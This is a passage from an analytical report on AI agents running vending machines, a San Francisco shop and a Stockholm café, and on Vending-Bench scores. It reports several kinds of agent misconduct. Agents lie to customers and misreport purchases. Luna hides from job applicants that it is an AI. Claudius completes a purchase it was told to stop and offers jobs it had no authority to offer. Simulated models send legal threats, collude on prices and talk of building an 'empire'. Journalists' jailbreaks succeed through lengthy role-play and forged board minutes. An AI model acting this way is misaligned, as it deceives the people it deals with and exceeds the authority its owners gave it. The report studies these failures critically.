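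However, some of Cash's odd language came from its instructions. Andon Labs listed an AI chief executive's talk of building an "empire" as the only worrying sign of power-seeking among its agents, and it saw no agent act on such talk or resist a shutdown. Backlund has said that Andon prompted a chief executive agent to build a vending empire, so an agent's use of the word is weak evidence of its ambitions.

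### Onions, wages and an election

A product engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash replied enthusiastically and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would then buy the onions elsewhere in January, and whichever side had gained from the change in price would pay the other the difference. Another employee told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 law that bans such contracts in the United States, and Cash cancelled the plan and apologised.

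Few human shopkeepers have heard of that law either, but most would wonder why a snack shop was betting on the price of onions, and might ask somebody before signing. The agents had looked up wholesale prices, as their procedures required, but no procedure told them to check whether the deal was legal.

Another employee reported seeing people take food from the fridge without paying. Claudius offered to message the unidentified thieves, then tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. The offer was well below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to employ anyone. When a colleague pointed this out, it replied that the decision would have needed the chief executive's approval anyway.

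Claudius had caused a bigger muddle earlier, when Andon asked it to hold a staff vote on a name for the new chief executive. One voter claimed to have heard from Tim Cook, then the head of Apple, that all 164,000 Apple employees supported the same suggestion. Claudius added 164,000 votes to the count and declared it a great day for democracy. Later an employee persuaded it that an entire part of Anthropic had voted for the name "Big Dawg", then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir", after a colleague called Mihir. Claudius eventually announced that Mihir himself was the new chief executive. According to Anthropic, the project's overseers had to take back control and give the post to Cash. Petersson remembers that the human winner resigned the next day.

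These mistakes did little harm because someone in the office knew better and said so. But they show a weakness that doesn't appear in the profit figures. Claudius could handle a transaction competently without knowing what it was authorized to agree to, or who could authorize it.

### Three weeks in a newsroom

By autumn Anthropic's employees had tired of teasing Claudius, so the company looked for new testers and invited the Wall Street Journal to host a machine. Its journalist Joanna Stern ran the trial and wrote the paper's account, which To Vima republished. The newsroom kiosk relied on an honour system and a camera, with no sensors or locks, and Stern stocked it by hand. Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 at a time without approval, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*.

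The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7, as in phase one. It followed the rules while only a handful of people could write to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages convincing Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all meant to last a day. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then told it that charging for goods broke a company rule, which he had made up. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and some bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newspaper later returned the PlayStation. The console costs several times the $80 limit, so a person presumably approved the purchase.

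After a week Anthropic switched to the phase-two version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. This worked for a while. Cash ended the free promotion, and Claudius turned down price cuts and special requests. Then Long sent Claudius a forged document stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation with a mission to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the newsroom. She added the minutes of an invented board meeting at which the directors had suspended Cash's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Cash, and after the two agents discussed it, Cash accepted the board's decision. Everything was free again, and the business was bankrupt at the end of the three weeks.

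Anthropic and Andon suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals because its context window had filled up. That fits the first collapse, which came after 140 messages about the Soviet Union. It also fits what Backlund had seen at Anthropic, where Claudius usually resisted tricks that took one or two messages but always gave in when someone built up a story over ten or more. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team behind the project, said the model in the experiment also had fewer guardrails than the public version of Claude. Another problem was how Claudius checked the forged minutes. A human manager would have called the owner to ask whether they were genuine, but Claudius asked Cash, who knew no more about them than it did.

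### Was Claude too nice to make money?

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from the way it trains Claude to be helpful. On this account, a model that has learned to satisfy the person it is talking to will behave in a shop like a friend who wants to be nice. Petersson gave the example of a customer who asks for an unusual product. He said a sensible shopkeeper waits to see whether five other people want it too, but Claudius ordered it right away.

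A good deal of evidence supports this. The discounts, free goods and refunds all went to people who asked for them, and most of the lies Andon found were meant to please a customer. Andon also found that its agents did better after somebody reminded them to make a profit. This suggests that the model can trade more carefully but does not do so by default.

Helpfulness does not explain all the mistakes, though. Accepting the customer's offer of $100 for Irn-Bru would have pleased the customer and made the shop about $85, but Claudius did not accept it. Claudius also sent payments to an account that did not exist, and its sister agent spent nearly all its cash on three items. Those were failures of judgement and bookkeeping that a ruthless agent could make just as easily. The newsroom's forged minutes worked as much because Claudius deferred to authority as because it tried to please people.

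The simple form of this explanation is harder to apply to later Claude models. In simulations in 2026, they agreed on prices with their rivals, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* and Tangermann's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Anthropic still sells these models as helpful assistants, so training for helpfulness evidently doesn't always make a model generous. Petersson attributes the change to newer reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The best test would be to put the same model in the same shop before and after its helpfulness training, with the same customers making the same requests, but this isn't possible in a real office because people remember the tricks they have already tried.

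### What made the shop improve?

Anthropic changed the models, tools, procedures and number of shops between the two phases, and customers changed their behaviour too. The company acknowledges that there was no clear boundary between the phases, because it and Andon kept adjusting the system throughout. Completely separating the effects of just five changes, each either present or absent, would take 32 versions of the shop.

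The procedures and the visible purchase costs seem most likely to have helped the shop, because it is easy to trace how they worked. Claudius had lost money on tungsten by quoting prices without knowing its costs, and it now had to look up a price before quoting one. But this is Anthropic's judgement from watching the shop, and nobody ran a second shop without the rules for comparison. The evidence that Cash helped is weaker. Discounts fell after it arrived, but Anthropic had also rewritten Claudius's prompts, and employees had become bored with asking for deals.

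The customers probably affected the shops' results a lot. The newsroom's shop used the same kind of model and the same AI boss as Anthropic's, but it had 70 new customers determined to get free things. It failed within two weeks. Part of the improvement at Anthropic may therefore have come from customers no longer trying so hard to get free things.

The extra locations could also have made the results look better, because Anthropic's profit chart combines all the machines. A bad sale that pushes one small shop into a loss for the week may not put four machines into a loss overall, so the chart could show fewer losing weeks even if the agent had learned nothing.

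In 2026, Andon moved Claudius and Cash to a newer version of Sonnet, which provided better evidence about the models. Backlund told Latent Space that Claudius had become better at avoiding prices that were too low, so it no longer needed Cash to restrain it. Cash now ran new projects, such as selling mystery boxes, while Claudius dealt with daily requests. They still got in each other's way. When Cash ordered Claudius to leave a purchase alone, Claudius had already started the checkout and finished it before reading the message. Cash replied that this was the third time and that they would need to talk about Claudius's job.

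By June 2026, Petersson was saying that the Anthropic machine had done so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and that he doubted humans could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). His company earns its money by testing and deploying such agents, so he is not a neutral judge, and his remarks came without financial accounts to support them.

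Lichtenberg's colleagues at Fortune magazine also ran a small test. About 25 editors and reporters asked an Andon agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference, and tried to trick it as the Journal's staff had done. One sent a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior people at the magazine, which Vendo rejected. It also refused when a staff member asked it to shut itself down and hand over to a human. That may have been right, since the customer had no authority over it, but an owner would want to be sure that Vendo would comply if someone with authority asked. Vendo had more trouble with ordinary orders. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the supplies arrived just in time.

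## What happened when AI agents ran a store and a café with human staff?

In the office shops, Andon Labs staff stocked the fridge and most of the customers worked in the building. In April 2026 the company moved to premises on ordinary streets and let its agents hire people. The agent Luna runs Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and the agent Mona runs Andon Café in Stockholm. A bad decision by either agent can now make an employee's working day worse as well as lose money.

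### The terms of the lease

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco, for a reported $7,500 a month. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, the company gave Luna $100,000 to spend, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and run it at a profit. SFist (2026) mentions only one other condition, that Luna spend less than the $100,000. The company said in its launch announcement, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, that Luna could "do whatever it wanted" with the space.

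Claudius had a narrower task in Anthropic's office, where the fridge was already in place and people expected snacks from it. Luna had to decide what kind of shop to open. Rent for the three-year lease comes to $270,000. If that came out of Luna's $100,000 budget, the money would cover about 13 months' rent, and the shop would need income from sales to last the full lease.

Luna started on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later model in the same line as the ones behind Claudius. Reports differ on whether Andon Labs upgraded it. Stan still named Sonnet 4.6 in mid-August, but a week later TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article from The Decoder, named the larger Claude Opus 4.8. TechFeed also dates the store's opening a year too early, so its details may be unreliable. Luna worked through email, a phone line, the card and the shop's security cameras.

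### Candles, a mural and an empty rota

Luna chose the concept, designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, and hired a muralist to paint its logo, according to Stan and PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. It stocked books, games, prints, candles and branded merchandise. The books included Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* and *Superintelligence*, in which Nick Bostrom argues that a machine much cleverer than people could escape their control.

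Luna made the same kind of stocking mistakes as Claudius had with tungsten, but on a larger scale. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reported that Luna bought too many candles, and Shop! Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* reported that it bought too many toilet seat covers. Luna also left the shop windows empty, which a human shopkeeper would probably have noticed on arriving each morning.

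Luna did better at finding people to supply and staff the shop. Thirteen days after opening, Luna wrote in a post called *On Running a Real Business* that it had got to know local artists, launched a book club and agreed consignment deals. These deals were a sensible way to fill the shelves, because the shop pays for an item only after it sells. Luna also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire. TechFeed says it negotiated their pay too, although Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their wages. Fortune (2026) reported that Luna had hired two full-time workers by June. In August, a part-time employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that he was one of three people Luna had hired before the summer's dismissal.

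Some applicants did not know that an AI was interviewing them. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, which summarises the launch announcement, Luna chose not to tell candidates that it was an AI when it judged that this would hurt its chances of hiring them. Andon had found that its office agents mostly lied to satisfy whoever was asking them for something, whereas Luna's silence served the shop. Luna's judgement was probably right, since some people would rather not work for a program, but those people most needed to know. If an owner writes "make a profit" and says nothing about recruitment, the agent has to decide how honest to be in job interviews.

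SFist reported that Luna hired staff but failed to schedule any of them for opening day. Less than two weeks later, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that it was still making scheduling mistakes and placing large orders the shop didn't need. Luna told the station that it could turn a profit in three months. Andon's founders thought this unlikely, and the shop did not turn a profit in that time.

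### Working for Luna

Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the news site SFGate, who visited and described the routine the shop had settled into by September. The reporter took a can of Olipop, a brand of soda, to the counter, but the clerk, Felix, could not sell it. The reporter had to pick up a telephone and order it from Luna, which replied that the shop did not sell lollipops. After they cleared this up, Luna put the sale through and the reporter tapped a card to pay.

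The clerk could have done this in a few seconds. Making customers phone the manager makes sense if part of the aim is to let visitors talk to the AI, but it is a strange rule for a shop that needs sales. The rule may therefore have cost the shop some money that a better agent could not have earned back.

Felix told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside "an AI that has a checklist". Luna tracked deliveries and wrote to suppliers. When Luna asked for something from the back room, Felix sometimes ignored the request because he did not want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He still thought Luna was a decent manager and liked its flexibility when staff needed time off. The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires called the job the easiest he had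 ever had and his boss "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried that Luna was not running the shop profitably.

These reports make the results harder to interpret. A clerk who ignores a bad instruction corrects the agent's mistake without leaving a trace in the shop's accounts. If the staff had obeyed every message, the results might have looked worse. Leaving the floor unsupervised, for example, could have led to theft. But employees who can safely ignore an AI manager may also ignore its good ideas.

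### Seventeen late arrivals

In July 2026 Luna agreed to dismiss one of its employees, though the details suggest it found dismissing anyone very hard. Andon Labs called the dismissal the first known case of an AI boss firing a human, and the announcement brought headlines such as The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026).

Luna had written a staff handbook six days before the hiring. According to TechFeed, three late arrivals without notice within 30 days would lead to a formal warning under the handbook, and further lateness would lead to dismissal. The handbook then dropped out of Luna's working memory. The document still existed, but Luna did not look it up when dealing with staff.

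The employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. On one of them, the employee was working alone and the shop opened 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. The employee also left the shop floor without permission, ignored instructions and bought snacks on the company card. Stan reports that Luna responded over several months with increasingly strong warnings and extra training, but took no step that affected the employee's contract. Luna had also told staff not to worry too much about being late, according to colleagues cited in 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), which summarises a report in TIME.

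Eventually a staff member at Andon Labs asked Luna to find and reread its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then identified the pattern and proposed a formal warning. The staff member replied that people from the company had already spoken to the employee formally and in person several times, without success. Luna then decided to dismiss the employee and recommended doing so in a conversation, which meant a human had to do it. People at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

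The company acknowledged its part in this, writing in a statement that Pirate Wires quotes that Luna had "needed a nudge from us". Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner, and that the case did not show an AI being more ruthless than a person.

He attributes the delay to Luna's limited memory, and the numbers support this. Since the employee was on time for only six shifts, the third late arrival must have come by the ninth shift. Luna had recorded six late arrivals, and its handbook required a formal warning after three within 30 days. So even its incomplete records probably contained enough evidence for a warning, but it had lost the rule requiring one. A spreadsheet that counted late arrivals and sent Luna a message at the third would have solved this, much as showing Claudius the purchase cost of each item helped it stop selling below cost.

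Forgetting the handbook only partly explains Luna's leniency, because a manager with no written policy would still notice that somebody was late three times out of four. Luna saw at least six of these late arrivals and reassured the staff anyway. That looks more like Claudius's readiness to give discounts, except that the leniency went to an employee instead of a customer. Colleagues who came on time bore the consequences, as did anyone waiting outside for those 68 minutes.

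It is also unclear how far the decision was Luna's. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* describes Luna as agreeing to the dismissal after further prompting, and a model that tends to go along with the person it is talking to could have treated the staff member's reply as a request. But Luna may instead have been responding to new facts in the reply, and if earlier conversations counted as warnings, dismissal was the next step under the handbook. Both explanations predict dismissal, so the outcome doesn't show which is right.

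This question could not be tested further with a human manager, but an agent's decision can be replayed. Andon Labs could give the same model the saved record repeatedly, present the new facts neutrally, and count how often it chose dismissal. It could also change one fact, for instance by telling the model that the earlier conversations had helped. If the model still recommended dismissal, it was probably following the staff member's lead. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presents the episode as an early glimpse of life under an AI boss, but for this employee the decision that mattered was the choice by someone at Andon Labs to ask the agent.

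### A café without a stove

Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, took charge of Andon Café in Stockholm's Vasastan district on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today (2026). Its instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the operational details itself. It had a budget of about $21,000, a fifth of Luna's. Human baristas make the coffee and serve customers, and Mona sends them instructions on Slack.

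Mona set the business up well, as Landymore (2026) acknowledged in an otherwise mocking article, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. It arranged electricity and internet, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers. It applied for the café's food permits, chose the coffee beans and set the prices. To find baristas, it advertised on LinkedIn, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the offers.

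In its first week of ordering supplies for the café, Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the baristas said they could not cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the fresh sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and named it the "Hall of Shame". Business Today wrote that most customers do not know an AI manages the café.

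Mona also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits. Some of these purchases were less foolish than they sound, since baristas who changed gloves ten times a day between them would use up 1,500 pairs in about five months, and napkins keep even longer. The purchases were still unwise for a business with so little cash, but they would not ruin a café with plenty of customers.

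Bread orders were a more serious problem. On some days Mona ordered too much, and on others it missed the supplier's deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon's technical staff, blamed Mona's limited context window. She told the Associated Press that once an earlier order falls outside that window, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past".

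That would explain duplicate orders and a missed delivery, but not the eggs or the tinned tomatoes. The mistake with the eggs happened because Mona lacked a fact about the kitchen, which it may never have had. In the case of the tomatoes, Mona correctly noticed that fresh ones were going off, but chose a replacement that would have suited soup rather than the food the café was making.

The most informative result from the café's first month is that Mona handled permits better than bread orders, although an outdoor seating permit sounds harder to get. A permit application has a form to complete and a clear end, and the official who reads it will usually say if something is missing. Bread has to arrive every morning, in a quantity that depends on yesterday's sales and what is already in the kitchen. Ordering it is close to the bounded task of reordering cola, but Mona had to remember to do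 it repeatedly while managing everything else. Luna had the same trouble with the rota and the handbook. One agent ran on Gemini and the other on Claude, so the problem is not limited to one company's model.

Andon Labs has also put AI agents in charge of radio stations. These test less of a manager's job, since the agents have no staff to schedule or supplies to order. They may be a fairer test of whether an agent can keep an audience, which the agents running the shop and the café have not managed so far.

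### What the businesses earned

The café sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink in its first few weeks, the Associated Press reported in May in an article carried by PBS. Over the same weeks, Mona used up more than $16,000 of its $21,000. Its supervisors at Andon hoped that this was mostly one-off setup costs, which is plausible because a café buys its furniture and pays for its permits only once.

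The café was still losing money in November, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. This suggests that set-up costs were not the main problem. On most days the café recorded fewer than ten purchases, and on many of those days it took in no more than the cost of Mona's tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge for using a model.

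The café's sales have almost certainly fallen since the spring, when it took in $5,700 in under four weeks, or more than $200 a day. With fewer than ten purchases a day, the average customer would have to spend over $20 to match that, which is a lot for coffee and a sandwich. Perhaps people came once to see the AI café and did not come back. The weather may also have contributed, since few people want to sit outside in Stockholm in November. Sales for a full year would help to separate these two explanations.

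An owner who runs a quiet café alone spends nothing extra while waiting for customers, whereas an agent that keeps checking messages and stock adds to the token bill even when nobody comes in. Cheaper models would reduce that bill, but at ten purchases a day the café could hardly pay its baristas even if Mona were free.

Andon Market started with more money and has lost more. Its bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to 凤凰网's summary of TIME. Lukas Petersson thought lenient management and poor business judgement might both have contributed to the losses, and expected future models to improve with more training on business situations. SFGate reported a balance of $60,000 in September and revenue far below the cost of tokens. Its reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found nobody else in the shop. When IEEE Spectrum's journalist spoke to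 Felix about an hour into a shift, two people had visited, and both had taken free pins and stickers and bought nothing.

The fall of $38,814 probably understates the loss. Two full-time workers on San Francisco's minimum wage, a little over $19 an hour, would cost more than $6,000 a month. With the reported rent, the total is above $13,500 a month, or $54,000 for the four months from the opening to mid-August, excluding stock. Either the shop sold far more than its visitors' descriptions suggest, or Andon Labs paid some of the bills from another account. The second seems likelier, because Andon holds the lease and employs the staff. If so, nobody outside the company can tell how much the shop lost.

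### Experiment or advertisement?

Barmann (2026) wrote in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Andon Market has no clear purpose except as "a marketing tool for the startup behind it", and conceded that the article itself gave the company more of the attention it wanted. The company does have a product to market, since in September it opened Pion, the software it uses to run these businesses, to outside users through a waiting list. In April, Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) described the shop as "part store and part social experiment". The founders had said at the start that they did not expect it to be lucrative, which makes it an odd test of whether an AI can make a profit.

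SFGate's reporter could not see how the experiment would give a proper result, since Luna made no money, sold nothing people wanted and needed humans to approve its decisions. Willison objects that the experiment uses up the time of people outside the company. The customers in Anthropic's office knew about Claudius and mostly enjoyed the game. But a wholesaler who takes Mona's order or a city official who reads its permit application has not agreed to take part in an experiment, and neither had the job applicants who thought they were talking to a human manager. Each of them may lose only an hour, but the benefit goes to the company running the experiment.

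Andon Labs replies that AI will soon manage people anyway, and that it is better to find the problems now. Hanna Petersson told the Associated Press that the company wanted to see "what ethical questions arise" when an AI employs people and runs a business. The launch announcement presented the shop as safety research that would document the ways agents fail. The founders told ABC News that it offered a peek at a possible future (Leib, 2026, *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*). Luna's post addressed the criticism that the shop proves only that people find AI interesting. It accepted that some customers came out of curiosity, but said this would not sustain a three-year lease, because novelty "brings people in once". The shop was empty in September, which suggests that Luna was right about novelty.

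Andon's reply is partly convincing. Andon disclosed in its announcement that Luna had hidden what it was from applicants, and admitted in its account of the dismissal that Luna had to be prompted. A company that wanted only to sell an AI manager would have left both out. But admitting failures does a company little harm when people enjoy reading about them, and the eggs have probably brought Andon more attention than a well-run café would have. The reply also does little to answer Willison, because a good reason to run an experiment doesn't settle who should have to take part in it without being asked.

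The two trials produced evidence even if they were also publicity. They showed that current agents can recruit staff for premises, get permits and open a business to the public with little help. Few people would have expected this of the model that ran Anthropic's fridge a year earlier. The same agents also lost track of their own rules and orders within weeks.

The losses are much harder to interpret. Many new shops and cafés lose money in their first months, when they have paid for fittings and stock but have few regular customers, and many close. Andon Labs has no matched business run by a human who started with the same lease, budget and instructions. A human might also have struggled to sell candles and board games in Cow Hollow with rent of $7,500 a month, or might have chosen to sell something else. The lease runs until about 2029, so Andon still has time to test this. If it handed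 the shop to an experienced manager for a few months, with the remaining money and the same staff, and then gave it back to Luna, it would at least learn whether a human could make a profit there.

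## How well do models run a simulated vending business, and how fast are they improving?

Andon Labs uses a simulation called Vending-Bench to test different models on running the same business. It reused the simulation's code for Anthropic's office shop. The leaderboard for the current version lists more than 60 models. In early 2025, models often ruined their business after misreading a delivery date. The best models now turn $500 into about $16,000 in a simulated year. That is three times the record of a year earlier, but about a quarter of what Andon thinks a good strategy could earn.

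### The first version

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether a language model can keep doing several easy jobs for months without losing track of them. The model has to order stock, fill a vending machine, set prices and pay a small fee.

Each simulated morning, the agent received a list of what had sold and any new emails. It could then search the web for products, write to wholesalers and check its storeroom and bank balance. It had to instruct a second agent, which stood in for a human worker, to fill the machine's slots, change prices and collect the cash. Each action took between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent could also skip to the next morning. It started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2 for the location. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

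Software simulated the suppliers and customers. When the agent emailed a real wholesaler, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the reply using facts about that company. GPT-4o also chose each product's reference price, daily unit sales at that price, and price elasticity, which sets how strongly sales respond to price. The program then adjusted sales for the weekday, month, weather and variety of goods in the machine, and added random noise.

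Suppose a drink sells ten cans a day at a reference price of $2, with an elasticity of −1.5. If the agent charges 10% more, $2.20, sales fall by 15%, to 8.5 cans. With a wholesale price of $1, daily profit rises only from $10 to $10.20. But if the agent keeps the price at $2 and negotiates the wholesale price down to 60 cents, profit rises to $14. In a market like this one, an agent gains far more from buying cheaply than from fine-tuning its prices, and this mattered a great deal in later scores.

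### One person and nine models

Backlund and Petersson ran each of nine models five times and scored them on net worth, which included unsold stock at its wholesale price. For comparison, one person who knew nothing about the task played for five hours through a chat window, with the same instructions and tools as the models.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,218. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, and the person finished with $844. The other seven models did worse than the person, and four ended with less than the $500 they started with.

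Results varied widely around the averages. Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in cash, because Sonnet tended to order new products when it already had plenty in the storeroom. The person never came close to bankruptcy and thought it would be very unlikely if they played again.

The person also had less time, and their five hours covered only 67 simulated days. The business gained $344 in that period, or about $5 a day. The average o3-mini run gained $407, but it kept selling for 86 days and then carried on without sales, so it earned less per day. Sonnet earned more per day than both, and it noticed that sales rose at weekends, which the person missed. One player who had to learn the rules along the way is weak evidence of how well people perform.

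### Deliveries that had not arrived

Most of the failed runs began when the agent tried to stock the machine before its order had arrived. After placing an order, the agent received an email with the expected delivery date. It sent its assistant to fill the machine that morning, but the goods often came later in the day, so the assistant reported an error. Instead of trying again in the afternoon, as a person would have, many of the models treated the error as a sign that something had gone badly wrong.

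In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, Sonnet searched for a support team that did not exist and then announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 daily fee kept coming out of its account, it wrote to the FBI to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". By then it had lost $24 and had $476 left. It repeatedly answered the software's prompts to continue its mission by saying that the business was dead.

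Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storeroom only once, before its order had arrived, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. It wrote to the supplier every day threatening legal action, shortening the deadline from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. The worst o3-mini run also began with a misread delivery. Later, the model typed the names of its tools as ordinary text instead of calling them, for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation stopped.

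A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up and began writing a story about itself as a listless agent checking its inbox. The character noticed the date on an old email, and the model worked out that its goods had arrived after it first tried to stock them. It then stocked the machine and made some sales. A fixed rule to restock only after receiving the email that confirms arrival would probably have saved many of the other runs, just as the instruction to look up prices helped Claudius.

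The daily fee was confusing but useful. When Backlund and Petersson removed it for GPT-4o mini, sales did not rise, because the model kept skipping to the next day without doing any business. With a $5 fee, every run ended before day 100.

### Did the models run out of memory?

A limited context window seems a natural explanation for the breakdowns in Vending-Bench, and Andon's staff later blamed one for Mona's forgotten bread orders. The Vending-Bench agent could keep notes, but it saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. If a full window caused the breakdowns, sales should have stopped around the time it filled.

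Sales usually did not stop when a model's context window filled. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window was full, and o3-mini for 34. Across the nine models, Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

But that figure depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25, long before its context window filled on day 111. Its average and worst results are identical, which suggests that only one of its runs counted. Without it, the correlation among the other eight models is about 0.81. Even that would not prove that full memory causes failure, because both events are dated in simulated days. A model that writes little and skips quickly from one morning to the next will reach a late date before its window fills, and also before it runs into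 trouble.

The better evidence comes from an experiment that changed only the size of the memory. GPT-4o mini ran with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with more memory. The experiment tested one small model with a few runs at each setting, so the result may not hold for today's models. Still, it makes a full window an unlikely explanation for agents that declared that a healthy business had failed. A false belief that the supplier has stolen the money causes harm while it is still in the window, as Claudius's belief that it was human did.

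### A harder year

Andon Labs released a second version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in November 2025, after several months of running real machines. The agent again starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, but it now runs the business for a full simulated year. Without sales, the money would last 250 days, and a run ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. The agent works for a company called Vendings and Stuff, the name Claudius had chosen for its shop in Anthropic's office.

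Several of the new difficulties also come from the real machines. Some suppliers quote absurd prices, or offer one deal and then switch to a worse one. Even honest suppliers try to get as much as they can. Deliveries come late, and a supplier the agent has relied on for months can go out of business. Unhappy customers write in at any time to demand refunds. To help the agent cope, this version has better tools for notes and reminders than the first.

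The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs per model. Unsold stock does not count, so Sonnet's habit of piling up goods would lower its score. The system prompt instructs the agent to maximise its profits and bank balance, and states that the agent "will be judged solely" on that balance. The prompt sets no penalty for how the agent reaches this goal. A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, because the length, rules and scoring all changed.

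### What could a good shopkeeper earn?

Andon estimated that a good strategy would earn $206 a day for 302 days, or $62,212. Adding the starting $500 gives about $62,700, which Andon rounds to $63,000. The other 63 days of the year presumably allow for finding suppliers and building up stock.

No skilled human has played the simulation, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, goes too far in writing that even the top models capture "only a small fraction of skilled-human performance". Andon calculated the $63,000 figure, having designed the market and knowing how its customers respond to prices. A good human shopkeeper without that knowledge might earn much less, and a very clever one might find something Andon overlooked.

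Measuring this would not be expensive. The person in the first experiment got through 67 simulated days in five hours, so a full year at that pace would take about 27 hours. At $30 an hour, that would cost about as much as one run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) prices at $810. Testing a dozen experienced shopkeepers would give a far better baseline than the calculation does.

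### The record since November 2025

The table lists the models that held the single-player record and gives each balance as a share of the $63,000. The latest score comes from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese media report on Andon's results.

| Model | Date | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 | 13% |
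| Claude Opus 4.7 | between February and June 2026 | $10,937 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | $16,484 | 26% |

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in late October and made it generally available on 10 November (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*). Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) presented Opus 5's $11,182 as the result of a contest between rival machines, but Andon's leaderboard lists it as a solo score.

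Current models also fail less often. GPT-6 Astra evidently got through the year in all five of its runs, because its average has a range of plus or minus $1,074, and the range would have been several times wider if one run had ended with nothing, as some did in early 2025. In the first version, every model used its tools less as the months passed. Andon Labs reports that the top models now work at a steady rate all year and are good at finding low prices, either by bargaining hard or by looking for better suppliers. The top models now rarely collapse, so the remaining differences between them have more to do with business skill.

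Gemini 4 Carbon earned about $44 a day on average, well below the $206 a day that Andon estimates a more skilled player could earn.

The scores also leave out the cost of running the model. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and cost $104 per run, so it would have about $14,320 left after paying for tokens, compared with about $14,700 for Astra. That shrinks the gap between them from more than $1,000 on the leaderboard to about $380, which an owner would hardly notice. Using the cheaper model would matter much more in the Stockholm café, where sales on many days only matched the token bill.

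### How fast is the record rising?

The record grew by a factor of 2.04 in the eight months from Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Opus 5, so it doubled in a little under eight months. From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon, it grew by a factor of 3.01 in just over 11 months, which is a doubling time of about seven months.

The pace behind these averages was irregular. From November to February, the record rose at a rate that would double it in five and a half months. From February to July, the doubling time was more than ten months, and from July to October it was about five and a half again.

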